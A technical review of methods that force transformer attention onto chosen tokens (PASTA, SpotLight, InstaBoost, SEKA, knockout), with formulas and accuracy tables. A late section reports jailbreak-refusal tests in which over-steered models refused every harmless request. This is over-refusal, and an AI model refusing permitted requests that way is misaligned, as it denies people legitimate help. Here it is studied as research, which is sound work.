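# Forcing a transformer's attention onto chosen tokens: effects on accuracy and what they show

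## How a transformer classifier uses attention, and three ways to change it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or patches of an image. It passes information between tokens through an operation called attention. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a weight that sets how much of one token's content goes into the updated representation of the other. A researcher can overwrite these weights while the model runs, or train the model to give larger weights to chosen tokens.

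Researchers usually do this because people already know which words decide a case. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, give the sentence pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the second contradicts the first, and the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" explain why. Words that an annotator marks as explaining the answer form a *rationale*. More generally, the *designated tokens* are those that an experimenter wants the model to attend to.

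Experiments have given conflicting results on whether pushing more of a classifier's attention onto chosen tokens improves its performance. It seems plausible that it would, and that the thorough approach is to do so in every layer. The experiments also differ considerably in what they change, so interpreting their results requires understanding how each method works.

### From tokens to a class

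The network starts by giving each token a vector. Each layer then adds to that vector. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention step and $m$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running sum is the *residual stream*, a term from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Only attention moves information between positions. If the class depends on both "sleeping" and "swims", then some attention step has to bring the two together.

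Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which run in parallel with their own learned weights. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$, turns the results into weights with a function called the softmax, and averages the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

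Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The scores $s_{ij}$ are the *logits*, and their exponentials are the unnormalised weights. Dividing by their sum makes the weights in row $i$, which cover everything token $i$ attends to, add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight on the others. The *attention mass* of a set of tokens is the total weight they receive in a row.

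Elhage and colleagues observe that the heads in a layer work independently and each adds its own output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can change one head without changing the others in that layer. They also separate where a head reads from, which the queries and keys determine, from what it moves, which the value and output matrices determine. Raising $A_{ij}$ therefore only scales up what $v_j$ already contains, and if that value vector contributes little, a large weight on it still has little effect. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "swims" also contains information from other tokens, so choosing a token in a later layer means choosing a position rather than a single word.

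To classify a text, the model needs a *readout token*, a position whose vector is used to make the final decision. BERT, the encoder used in much of the older work, puts a special token, [CLS], before the text and a separator, [SEP], after it. A BERT classifier usually applies a small trained layer to the last-layer vector at [CLS]. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the pre-trained model on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. They found that [CLS] attends very broadly in the last layer, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They had not fine-tuned the model for classification, so a finished classifier may well differ, but the result gives an idea of how broad attention can be before it is forced onto a few tokens.

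Some recent encoders have several readout tokens. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) analyzes one of them, Laya, which has 421 million parameters. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of answer options, each with a name and a description. A marker token stands in front of each option. After 28 encoder layers, two further transformer layers mix all the token vectors. A small network then turns the vector at each marker into a score, and the scores are converted into probabilities over the options.

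Vision transformers commonly follow the BERT pattern, with image patches as tokens and an added class token from which the prediction is read. A prompted language model has no special position for the class. It is a decoder, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next word from the last token of the prompt. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) used such models as classifiers by giving them a short biography followed by a prompt to complete the person's occupation. They counted an answer as right if the true occupation had the highest probability among 28 candidates. Most of the other tasks in the paper are text generation, where a failure can also mean broken formatting or repetitive prose.

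### Steering, supervision and removal

*Attention steering* changes the attention weights during inference and leaves the model's parameters as they are. Zhang and colleagues' method, PASTA, multiplies the weights of all non-designated tokens by a small number $\alpha$, usually 0.01, and rescales each row to sum to 1. SpotLight, introduced in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), checks how much attention the designated tokens already receive and boosts them only if the total falls short of a target. InstaBoost, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant to the logits of the designated tokens everywhere. Steering shows how the existing model's output changes when these tokens get more weight than the model would have given them. Because the parameters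 stay fixed, the later layers cannot adapt to the altered input. Steering also requires knowing the designated tokens for every new case at prediction time, which is easy for a fixed instruction but much harder for the informative words in an unlabelled text.

*Attention supervision* works through training instead. Stacey and colleagues gave each token a label $e_i$, 1 if it belonged to the human explanation and 0 otherwise, and divided by the number of marked tokens to get a target $d_i$. In the example above, with "dog" in both sentences, there are four marked tokens if each word is one token, and each has a target of a quarter. The loss that training minimises is then

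$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \left(a_{hi} - d_i\right)^2$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the attention from [CLS] to token $i$ in head $h$, $H$ is the number of supervised heads and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts against the ordinary classification loss. Taken literally the target is extreme, since it leaves no mass at all for unmarked tokens and demands an even split among the marked ones. But it is a pull and not a constraint. The classification loss pulls too, and the rest of the network can adjust to the new pattern. At test time the model gets the two sentences alone, with no rationale and no edited weights. So supervision answers whether a model can *learn* to classify well while attending to the designated tokens, which is a different matter from whether a finished model tolerates the change.

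Removal tests what a prediction depends on. In *attention knockout*, the experimenter sets the logits between chosen positions to minus infinity, so that their attention weights become zero. Geva and colleagues used it to trace how a model recalls facts. For instance, they blocked the last token of a prompt from attending to the subject of a sentence in a window of nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 or five of GPT-J. This blocks only the direct route in those layers. Information that reached a third token earlier can still arrive through that token, so a knockout without effect doesn't show that the blocked tokens were irrelevant. Khan and colleagues applied the same operation to Laya and could, for example, block each option's marker from attending to that option's name but not its description.

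A broader version prevents any position from attending to a token. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains (2025)* tested this on image classifiers with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, progressively zeroing the attention columns of the most influential tokens and tracking accuracy. For the standard vision transformers, the area under the curve of accuracy relative to the unmasked model was 0.79 with random masking and 0.33 with masking in an order based on the class token, so the choice of tokens matters a lot here. It would be a mistake to apply these results to steering, because hiding a token from every position is a much harsher change than halving its weight.

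*Head ablation* removes a head's entire output. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output with zero. Khan and colleagues mainly replaced it with its average over 80 ordinary inputs, and used zero as a check. Using the average disrupts later layers less, because they still receive something close to their usual input. Both methods remove the head's attention pattern and the content it moves together, so neither can separate their effects.

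Removing attention heads can also improve performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need (2025)* tests this by ablating, one at a time, the 144 heads in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Removing the most harmful head raised mean retrieval recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further. The task was retrieval, not classification, but the result suggests that what a trained model attends to does not always help it.

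### How far a change in the weights moves attention mass

The steering rules above look different, and yet a single formula covers them. Take one row of one head. Let $W_D$ be the sum of the unnormalised weights on the designated tokens and $W_R$ the sum on all the rest. The designated tokens then hold the mass $p = W_D/(W_D + W_R)$. Multiply their unnormalised weights by $m$ and the new mass is

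$$p' = \frac{m W_D}{m W_D + W_R} = \frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by $W_D + W_R$. Adding a constant $b$ to the logits comes to the same thing with $m = e^b$, because $\exp(s+b) = e^b \exp(s)$. PASTA scales the other tokens down by $\alpha$, which after rescaling equals $m = 1/\alpha$. In terms of odds, the rule is simply that $p/(1-p)$ grows by the factor $m$.

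With $\alpha = 0.01$, PASTA multiplies by 100. A head that had 2% of its mass on the designated tokens ends up with 67% there, and a head that had 10% ends up with 92%. An InstaBoost bias of 2.5, a value that Guardieiro and colleagues tried on a small synthetic reasoning model, multiplies by about 12 and takes the same two heads to 20% and 57%. SpotLight sets $m$ to the target divided by $p$. Putting that into the formula gives

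$$p' = \frac{t}{1 + t - p}$$

for a target $t$, which is what Venkateswaran and Contractor derive. The result falls slightly short of the target whenever there was a gap to close: with their usual target of 0.1, the 2% head moves to 9.3%, and the 10% head stays where it was. So "steering all heads" can mean filling two thirds of a row with the designated tokens or less than a tenth of it.

Under the same formula, each non-designated weight is multiplied by $1/(mp + 1 - p)$, while the proportions within each of the two groups stay the same. At $m = 100$, the other tokens lose about two thirds of their weight in the 2% head and more than nine tenths in the 10% head. A fixed multiplier therefore removes a larger share of the context's weight in heads that already attended more to the designated tokens. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on what the context contributed in those heads, because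 some of the lost weight may have been on an *attention sink*, a token such as [SEP] that receives much attention although it carries little content.

Setting $m = 0$ removes all attention to the designated tokens, which is knockout. At the other extreme, PASTA with $\alpha = 0$ would remove all attention to the other tokens in the steered heads, which Zhang and colleagues advise against. If $p$ is exactly zero, no finite $m$ can increase it. This is the case for every token that comes before the designated ones in a decoder, and for tokens too far from them in an encoder with local attention (in two thirds of Laya's encoder layers, attention reaches only 64 tokens to each side).

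The formula holds only for a single row at the moment of the edit. The next layer computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that the edit has already changed, so one can't predict the steered model by taking $p$ for all layers from an unedited run.

### What "every layer" leaves open

An experimenter who forces attention onto designated tokens must choose which query positions, heads and layers to change, and how strongly. The same five studies differ widely in these choices.

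| Study | Query positions | Heads | Layers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (PASTA) | all | selected; 25, 53 or 86 in LLaMA-7B | wherever the selected heads lie | $m = 100$ |
| Venkateswaran and Contractor (SpotLight) | all | all | all | $m = 0.1/p$, only if $p < 0.1$ |
| Guardieiro and colleagues (InstaBoost) | all | all | all | $m = e^b$, with $b$ tunable |
| Stacey and colleagues (supervision of BERT) | [CLS] only | 3 of 12 | last | $\lambda = 1$ |
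| Khan and colleagues (knockout) | option markers | all 16 | a window, such as 14 to 17 | $m = 0$ |

Query positions are probably the easiest of these to overlook. In BERT-base with a 128-token input, changing every row of every head means changing 18,432 attention distributions, whereas Stacey and colleagues supervised three. Changing only the [CLS] row affects what information the readout receives, while changing all rows also affects the representations of the other tokens, so that "bed" contains less information from "his" and "sleeping" less from "is". In the last layer, this distinction disappears for a classifier that reads only [CLS], because the other rows' outputs aren't used afterwards.

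*Head selection* chooses which heads to steer by testing them. Zhang and colleagues steered every head separately on samples of about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads by the result, and kept those near the top for all the tasks. Stacey and colleagues did something similar with supervision. *All-head steering* applies one rule to every head in every layer, without a test. What a head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the effects of steering in 12 layers combine. Steering methods can be compared in strength through $m$, but supervision cannot, because setting $\lambda = 1$ does not determine how much attention mass moves.

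This work has led to three views. Zhang and colleagues hold that steering every head lowers accuracy because it disturbs heads that serve other functions, so they favor steering only a selected few. Venkateswaran and Contractor, as well as Guardieiro and colleagues, hold that steering every head in every layer is safe and often useful as long as the change is small. The third view is that classifiers depend so little on exact attention patterns that much of this steering should hardly matter; the classic evidence for it comes from Michel and colleagues' ablations.

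## The view that steering every head lowers accuracy

The main evidence that steering every head lowers accuracy comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model with 1,024 attention heads. Steering a selected set of heads raised the model's score a lot, while steering all of them lowered it below the unsteered model's score. The rule and the designated tokens were the same both times, so the choice of heads must account for the difference.

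### How PASTA chooses its heads

PASTA scales the non-designated tokens down by $\alpha = 0.01$ in each steered head. A head with a mass of 0.05 on the designated tokens then ends up with

$$p' = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.05}{0.0595} \approx 0.84$$

Everything else in the input now shares a mass of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues preferred scaling the weights to adding a constant to them, because a large constant would make the weights on the designated tokens nearly equal and erase the head's own preferences among them. (This objection applies only to constants added after the softmax.)

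Testing every head of LLaMA-7B individually on four tasks took about four million steered examples. The researchers kept only the heads that ranked in the top $k$ on every task. This left 25, 53 and 86 heads for $k$ values of 300, 400 and 500, and they chose among these sets using validation data. The search also works with much less data. When they selected heads only for producing valid JSON, 200 examples gave a score of 95.04%, compared with 95.56% for 1,000.

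The top 500 includes nearly half of the model's 1,024 heads, so four unrelated rankings would share about 58 heads, since $1024 \times (500/1024)^4 \approx 58$. The actual overlap of 86, assuming it comes from all four rankings, suggests that some heads are useful across tasks, but they are far from sharply separated from the rest. In GPT-J, an older model with 448 heads, the top-350 rankings shared 153 heads, fewer than the 167 or so expected from unrelated rankings. So whether a head responds well to steering seems to depend a good deal on the task.

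### All heads against selected heads

In the main comparison, LLaMA-7B read a short biography followed by an instruction to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The designated tokens were those of the instruction. Without steering, the model's output was valid JSON in 60.00% of cases, and both valid and correct about the occupation in 54.94%. Steering 53 selected heads raised these figures to 96.64% and 85.09%.

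Zhang and colleagues compared steering a selected set of heads with steering one head at a time, all the heads in one layer, and every head in the model. Results varied widely from head to head and from layer to layer, and none of these alternatives worked as well as steering the selected set. Steering every head did worse than not steering at all, though they plot the drop without stating its size.

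They suggest that accuracy drops because steering every head amplifies the designated text at the expense of other information the model needs, and because it disturbs heads that had nothing to do with that text. As they steered more heads, the model followed the instruction more closely, but beyond some point its predictions of occupations became less accurate and, on another task, its text became less fluent. They therefore recommend steering a moderate number of heads, typically 50 to 150.

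Some of their other results show how large this trade-off can be. When they chose LLaMA-7B's heads using only the other three tasks, valid JSON rose to 88.16%, but the share with the right occupation fell to 49.08%, lower than without steering. Steering 153 heads in GPT-J on this task raised valid JSON from 28.83% to 91.50% but lowered correct occupations from 25.09% to 18.63%. Steering heads chosen for the JSON task alone raised correct occupations to 79.39%. So steering a selected set can do the same kind of harm they attribute to steering all heads. The recommended range also covers a different share of each model's heads, since 150 heads are about 15% of those in LLaMA-7B and a third of those in GPT-J.

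These numbers fit the first of the two reasons quite well. The occupation the model must give is in the biography, not the instruction, and the biography loses attention whenever the instruction gains it. The result may not apply to classification tasks, where the designated words are usually the evidence for the class.

### A test on classification

BiasBios, the task with 28 candidate occupations, comes closer to that situation. The first sentence of each biography states the person's occupation, and Zhang and colleagues steered attention onto it. With 86 selected heads, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 87.36% to 95.28%, or about 400 more correct answers in 5,000 test cases. Steering heads chosen without any BiasBios data still gave 93.54%, so most of the gain does not come from fitting the heads to this task. Putting asterisks around the first sentence in the prompt instead of steering gave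 90.62%.

All of this supports steering selected heads, but it does not show that steering every head would have lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested all-head steering on BiasBios. They plot the results in an appendix with those for whole layers and single heads, and comment there only on how much the results vary across layers and heads. Their statement that all-head steering does worse than the unsteered model is about JSON formatting.

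Another of their comparisons suggests that a looser selection of heads doesn't hurt classification. They steered heads that ranked high on any task, rather than only those that ranked high on every task. On the JSON task, this lowered LLaMA-7B's share of correct occupations from 85.09% to 74.49%. On BiasBios, it raised accuracy slightly, from 95.28% to 96.36% for LLaMA-7B and from 94.96% to 95.56% for GPT-J. The looser set still included only heads that had done well on some task, so this is very different from steering every head.

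The position of the designated text also complicates the comparison. In the JSON task the instruction comes last, so PASTA leaves the attention rows of the biography's tokens unchanged. In BiasBios the designated sentence comes first, so steering changes the row of every later token. All-head steering therefore affects much more of the input in BiasBios, but the designated sentence is also more informative there. It's hard to predict from the JSON result which difference would matter more.

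### Head sets in newer models

The models in these experiments are from 2021 and 2023. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) dropped the JSON formatting task because current models do it almost perfectly. They also replaced the scoring of a pronoun-rewriting task from the PASTA experiments, since an empty answer could earn a high score. They kept BiasBios and ran it on three Qwen3 and two Gemma-3 models.

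Their own method, SEKA, changes the key vectors of the designated tokens before the model computes attention. In its simplest form the edit is

$$k'_j = k_j + g P k_j$$

where $P$ projects the key onto certain directions and $g$ sets the strength. To find the directions, they gave the model the same text with a relevant and with an irrelevant question and compared the keys. Each set of keys in these models serves several attention heads, and such a set is called a key-value head. SEKA edits only the key-value heads whose keys differ between the two questions by more than a threshold, which they tuned on validation data.

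They also ran PASTA with three head sets. One came from the original search, which took about two hours. The other two came from SEKA's test for relevant heads, translated to attention heads in two ways, and took a minute or two to find. The table gives percent accuracy on BiasBios. Its last two columns are from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues replaced SEKA's learned directions with random ones and applied the edit with and without head selection.

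| Model | Unsteered | PASTA, original search | PASTA, SEKA's key-value heads | PASTA, transformed heads | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.84 | 87.84 | 89.58 | 79.34 | 86.62 | 71.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 81.04 | 86.32 | 77.30 | 87.26 | 74.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.22 | 88.46 | 85.52 | 74.98 | 88.02 | 88.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 89.90 | 78.02 | 71.42 | 82.58 | 85.60 | 77.16 |
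| Gemma-3-12B | 91.26 | 76.24 | 94.72 | 94.72 | 91.84 | 90.54 |

The PASTA results confirm that the choice of heads matters a lot, changing accuracy by more than 18 points in Gemma-3-12B. But steering only selected heads can still lower accuracy. In six of the 15 combinations, PASTA left the model less accurate than no steering did. The original search lowered accuracy by about 12 points in Gemma-3-4B and about 15 in Gemma-3-12B.

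The last two columns are more favorable to the view. Removing the selection lowered accuracy in four of the five models, by up to 15 points, and left those four below their unsteered accuracy. This is some of the most relevant evidence available because it directly compares steering all heads with steering selected heads on a classification task. Its weakness is that it used random directions. Editing a key raises a token's attention only if the added part matches the query, and there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to match. So the experiment may be better evidence about disturbing every head than about directing every head to the right sentence.

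The missing comparison is SEKA with its learned directions but no head selection. Li and colleagues appear to have run it by accident for one model, Gemma-3-12B, when their tuning on BiasBios produced a threshold of 0.00. SEKA steers a key-value head only if an average distance exceeds the threshold, and distances can't be negative, so every head must have passed. Accuracy was 93.04% with SEKA, against 91.26% unsteered. The edit was fairly gentle, lengthening each designated key by at most a fifth.

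If the PASTA runs reused the same threshold, the two scores of 94.72%, the best any method achieved on that model, also come from steering every head. The tie is only weak evidence for this, because the same two head sets also tied on a different task where the tuned threshold was well above zero. The random edits in that row would then also involve the same heads, and the 1.3-point difference between them would be due to chance. This is an inference from the settings, since Li and colleagues label none of these runs as all-head steering and favor selecting heads throughout. If it is correct, the result would count against the view that steering every head lowers accuracy.

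### What the unneeded heads do

Another way to test the view is to steer the heads that a selection method leaves out. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, using a text-generation task where a system instruction conflicts with a user's request, for instance when one asks for capitals and the other for lower case. They wanted the model to follow the system instruction. They calculated how much each text contributed through each head to the model's first output token, and selected the heads in which the user's request contributed more.

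Their method edits value vectors but not attention weights. By default, it multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting request by 0.25. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is how often the model followed the system instruction, averaged here over four versions of the prompt. An output counts as collapsed if it keeps repeating the same five-token sequence.

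| Heads edited | Mean accuracy (%) | Collapsed outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9 | not reported |
| selected | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| all | 83.0 | 0.29 |
| a random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| all except the selected | 9.8 | 0.38 |

Editing all heads did not lower accuracy. It gave slightly higher accuracy than editing only the selected heads on each of the four prompt versions. Editing a random half did much worse, presumably because it missed many of the heads that mattered, so on this task leaving out useful heads did far more harm than including unneeded ones. Zeng and colleagues base their case for selection on the collapsed outputs, which became 14 times as frequent. Editing only the unneeded heads barely changed accuracy but produced the most collapses (last row), which suggests that those heads cause the problem. Even so, the rate with all heads edited is about three outputs in 1,000.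 A classifier that outputs a single label cannot repeat itself, so any harm to classification would have to take another form.

Value editing is probably milder than attention steering, because values, unlike attention weights, do not have to add up to 1. When Zeng and colleagues enlarge the values of one instruction, the tokens outside the two conflicting texts still contribute the same amount in that layer, so Zhang and colleagues' worry about losing other essential information applies much less.

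In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues also tested actual attention steering. They applied PASTA's reweighting to all heads and to their selected heads, tuning its strength in both cases as carefully as they tuned their own method. They report that attention steering reached 58% to 79% accuracy, below value editing in every setting. Their discussion does not give separate results for the two sets of heads. If the range covers both, then steering every head made the model follow the system instruction far more often than no steering did, at least once the strength had been tuned for it.

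In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) more or less take it for granted that steering every head lowers accuracy. They disguised Java programs by renaming variables, adding dead code and making similar changes, then asked models whether a given statement about a program's output was true or false. The models could write out their reasoning first. Automatic analysis identified the parts of each program that connect its input to its output, and attention was steered onto those. On one of the two benchmarks, the disguise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.49% to 64.01%, and steering raised it to 77.38%. The weakest recovery was on the other benchmark, where the disguise lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-6.7B from 78.98% to 66.93% and steering raised it to 70.25%.

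They steered only late layers, and about a quarter of the heads in each. They said they wanted to avoid disrupting unrelated attention patterns, but none of their four research questions compares this design with steering every head. Their results show that sparse steering works, but not whether the sparsity was necessary.

Rong and colleagues select the heads that already attend most to the designated tokens, whereas Zeng and colleagues select the heads in which the wrong text dominates. These criteria seem to conflict, yet each worked on its own tasks, which makes it harder to believe that only one fixed group of heads is safe to steer. It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that some heads matter much more than others for a given task, and that steering the rest brings little benefit and some risk.

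### The missing test in a fine-tuned classifier

These four studies all use decoders that answer a prompt, not fine-tuned classifiers, and only BiasBios and the true-or-false questions about programs are classification tasks. None of the studies includes a direct test, which would raise the attention on designated words in every layer of a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT and compare the resulting accuracy with that from the same change in a single layer.

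Such a test would also need to vary the strength of the steering, because the experiments that found harm did not. The clearest drop from steering all heads was on JSON formatting, where PASTA multiplied the odds of the designated tokens by 100 in every head. Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ only when steering selected heads, and found that the results changed little. A multiplier that works for 53 heads may be far too large for 1,024, and Venkateswaran and Contractor report gains from steering every head at a much lower strength.

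## The view that every layer can be steered if the change is small

Venkateswaran and Contractor steered every head in every layer of seven language models, and all seven got better at following instructions and answering questions. They attribute this to SpotLight adding attention only where the designated tokens have too little of it. Guardieiro and colleagues also steer everywhere, but with a fixed bias that is often much stronger. Both groups think selecting heads is unnecessary.

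### How much attention each rule moves

Where the designated mass $p$ is below the target $t$, SpotLight adds $\log(t/p)$ to the designated tokens' logits, which gives the multiplier $t/p$ described earlier. Since $p$ lies between 0 and $t$, the denominator of the resulting mass lies between 1 and $1+t$, and therefore

$$\frac{t}{1+t} \;\le\; p' = \frac{t}{1+t-p} \;\le\; t$$

With the usual target of 0.1, every row that SpotLight edits ends with a designated mass between 0.091 and 0.1. A head that starts at 0.05 goes to $0.1/1.05 \approx 0.095$, whereas PASTA's rule would take it to 0.84. The other tokens keep 95% of their weight under SpotLight and 17% under PASTA. At this target, SpotLight never reduces their weight by more than about 9% in any row.

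This bound limits the mass but not the multiplier, because $t/p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The table compares SpotLight with fixed multipliers. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned InstaBoost's multiplier between 1 and 20.

| Mass before steering | SpotLight, $t = 0.1$ | InstaBoost, $m = 5$ | InstaBoost, $m = 20$ | PASTA, $m = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
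| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.682 | 0.896 | 0.977 |

SpotLight makes its largest changes in heads that almost ignore the designated tokens. When a head's attention mass on those tokens is below 0.001, SpotLight multiplies their weights by more than PASTA does. InstaBoost hardly affects such heads and mostly changes the ones that were already attending to the designated tokens. If steering every head is risky because it disturbs heads with unrelated functions, SpotLight is riskier than InstaBoost, even though it moves less attention overall.

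### SpotLight on seven models

The IFEval benchmark has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Venkateswaran and Contractor designated the instructions and counted a response as correct if it followed all of them. They also sampled 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and designated the facts needed for the answer, which are in two of the ten paragraphs that come with each question. They used a target of 0.1 throughout, and for comparison ran PASTA on 75 selected heads per model. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on IFEval and of exactly matching answers on HotpotQA.

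| Model | IFEval, unsteered | IFEval, PASTA | IFEval, SpotLight | HotpotQA, unsteered | HotpotQA, PASTA | HotpotQA, SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 59 | 62 | 64 |
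| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 63 |

On average, SpotLight added almost 8 points on IFEval and about 4 on HotpotQA, while PASTA added about 1 on each. (Venkateswaran and Contractor state the average IFEval gain as 26%, but the relative gains in their table average 18%. The 26% belongs to the smallest model.)

The HotpotQA result is more relevant to classification because the designated tokens are evidence rather than an instruction. But steering also gave the models a large hint by increasing their attention to the right facts, while the unsteered models had to find those facts among ten paragraphs. PASTA used the same hint and gained less, so the hint can't fully explain the improvement. A fairer baseline would have marked the facts in the prompt, as the PASTA experiments did with asterisks.

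### One layer against all layers

Venkateswaran and Contractor then varied which heads of Llama 3.1 8B they steered on IFEval. Steering within a single layer, whether one head or all of them, gave very uneven results, often worse than no steering. Steering one head in every layer beat the unsteered model, and steering every head in every layer worked best. Granite 3.1 8B behaved similarly. They conclude that information about the instructions is spread across the model, so a change to one head or layer can't make much use of it.

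Some of the unevenness is probably due to chance, since a small edit changes the wording of many responses and an accuracy near 42% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points. The improvement from steering one head in every layer is harder to attribute to chance. Head 5 in one layer has no particular relation to head 5 in the next, so this method steers 32 fairly arbitrary heads out of 1,024. It helped, while steering all 32 heads of a single layer often did not, which suggests that spreading the edit across layers matters more than finding the right heads.

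The PASTA experiments on LLaMA-7B showed similar unevenness, but steering everything lowered the score there and gave the best score here. Several things differ:

- **Strength.** PASTA's multiplier was 100 in every head, while SpotLight never raises the designated mass above 0.1.
- **Models.** LLaMA-7B is a base model. Venkateswaran and Contractor used instruction-tuned models, which already had practice with the kind of text that the steering emphasises.
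- **Tasks.** The JSON task needed an occupation from the biography, which lost attention to the instruction. In HotpotQA, the facts needed for the answer gained attention.
- **Metric.** IFEval checks only whether a response follows the instructions. A response of the right length could neglect the question and still pass, so IFEval would miss much of the harm that appeared on the JSON task.

The disagreement seems most likely to come from how strongly each method steers attention, but neither study applied the other's rule to every head. Metrics alone don't explain it, because Venkateswaran and Contractor also used ComplexBench, which penalises responses that get the underlying task wrong, and SpotLight still improved most categories, especially structure and formatting.

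### Too much steering

In one demonstration, Venkateswaran and Contractor asked Qwen2.5 7B a question about investments and told it not to discuss them. Without steering, the model discussed Bitcoin anyway. It followed the instruction with a target of 0.1 but produced incoherent text with an extreme target.

SpotLight's refusal tests are more relevant to classification. A system prompt listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any request about them and to answer everything else. These instructions were the designated tokens. Many of the harmless requests sounded harmful, such as one asking how to "kidnap" an audience's attention in a speech. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, SpotLight increased refusals of harmful requests by 6.2% on average. It also improved the handling of harmless ones by about 2%, though two models got slightly worse. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B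 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

Two of the models steered with PASTA refused every harmless request. PASTA steered only 75 heads, about 7% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, so steering a small share of a model's heads can badly over-steer it. This is probably the best evidence that the strength of steering matters more than its coverage. It isn't conclusive, because the examples used to select the heads may also have favored refusal, as Venkateswaran and Contractor note.

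SpotLight has the same problem at higher targets, where the models refuse more harmful requests but also answer noticeably fewer harmless ones. *The Safety Operator* (2026) attributes this to the fact that these methods can strengthen an instruction but never weaken it. They therefore can't help with a harmless request that the unsteered model already refuses.

The highest safe target is uncertain. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that IFEval accuracy stayed fairly stable as they varied the target. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that an independent re-implementation performed much worse at a target of 0.3, and uses 0.1 instead, based on a search on IFEval. If the re-implementation is right, the safe range is narrow, because even a target of 0.3 removes at most 23% of the other tokens' weight in any row.

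Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested a version that changes the weights after the softmax to match the target exactly. It did worse than SpotLight, and its accuracy dropped considerably at higher targets. They attribute this to sudden shifts in how attention is distributed, but the exact version also increases attention more for the same target. If a head starts with 0.05 of its attention on the chosen tokens and the target is 0.5, SpotLight raises that share to only $0.5/1.45 \approx 0.34$, while the exact version raises it to 0.5.

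### A fixed bias in every head

In the InstaBoost experiments, the designated tokens are an instruction placed before the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues justify giving them the same bias in every head with a simplified theory of reasoning, in which parts of the prompt act as rules that make new facts true. Suppose that $r$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply at some step. With a multiplier of $m$, each rule gets the weight

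$$w_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{m}{rm + k}, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{rm + k}$$

and a new fact becomes true only if the rules supporting it have enough weight. With one instruction rule, nine others and $m = 10$, the weight of each other rule drops from $1/10$ to $1/19$. Text that tries to override the instruction by forcing or erasing a fact must now be 1.9 times as strong. But useful context becomes weaker by the same factor, and if it had little weight to spare, the model stops using it. On a small model trained for this kind of reasoning, a bias of 2.5 ($m \approx 12$) lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

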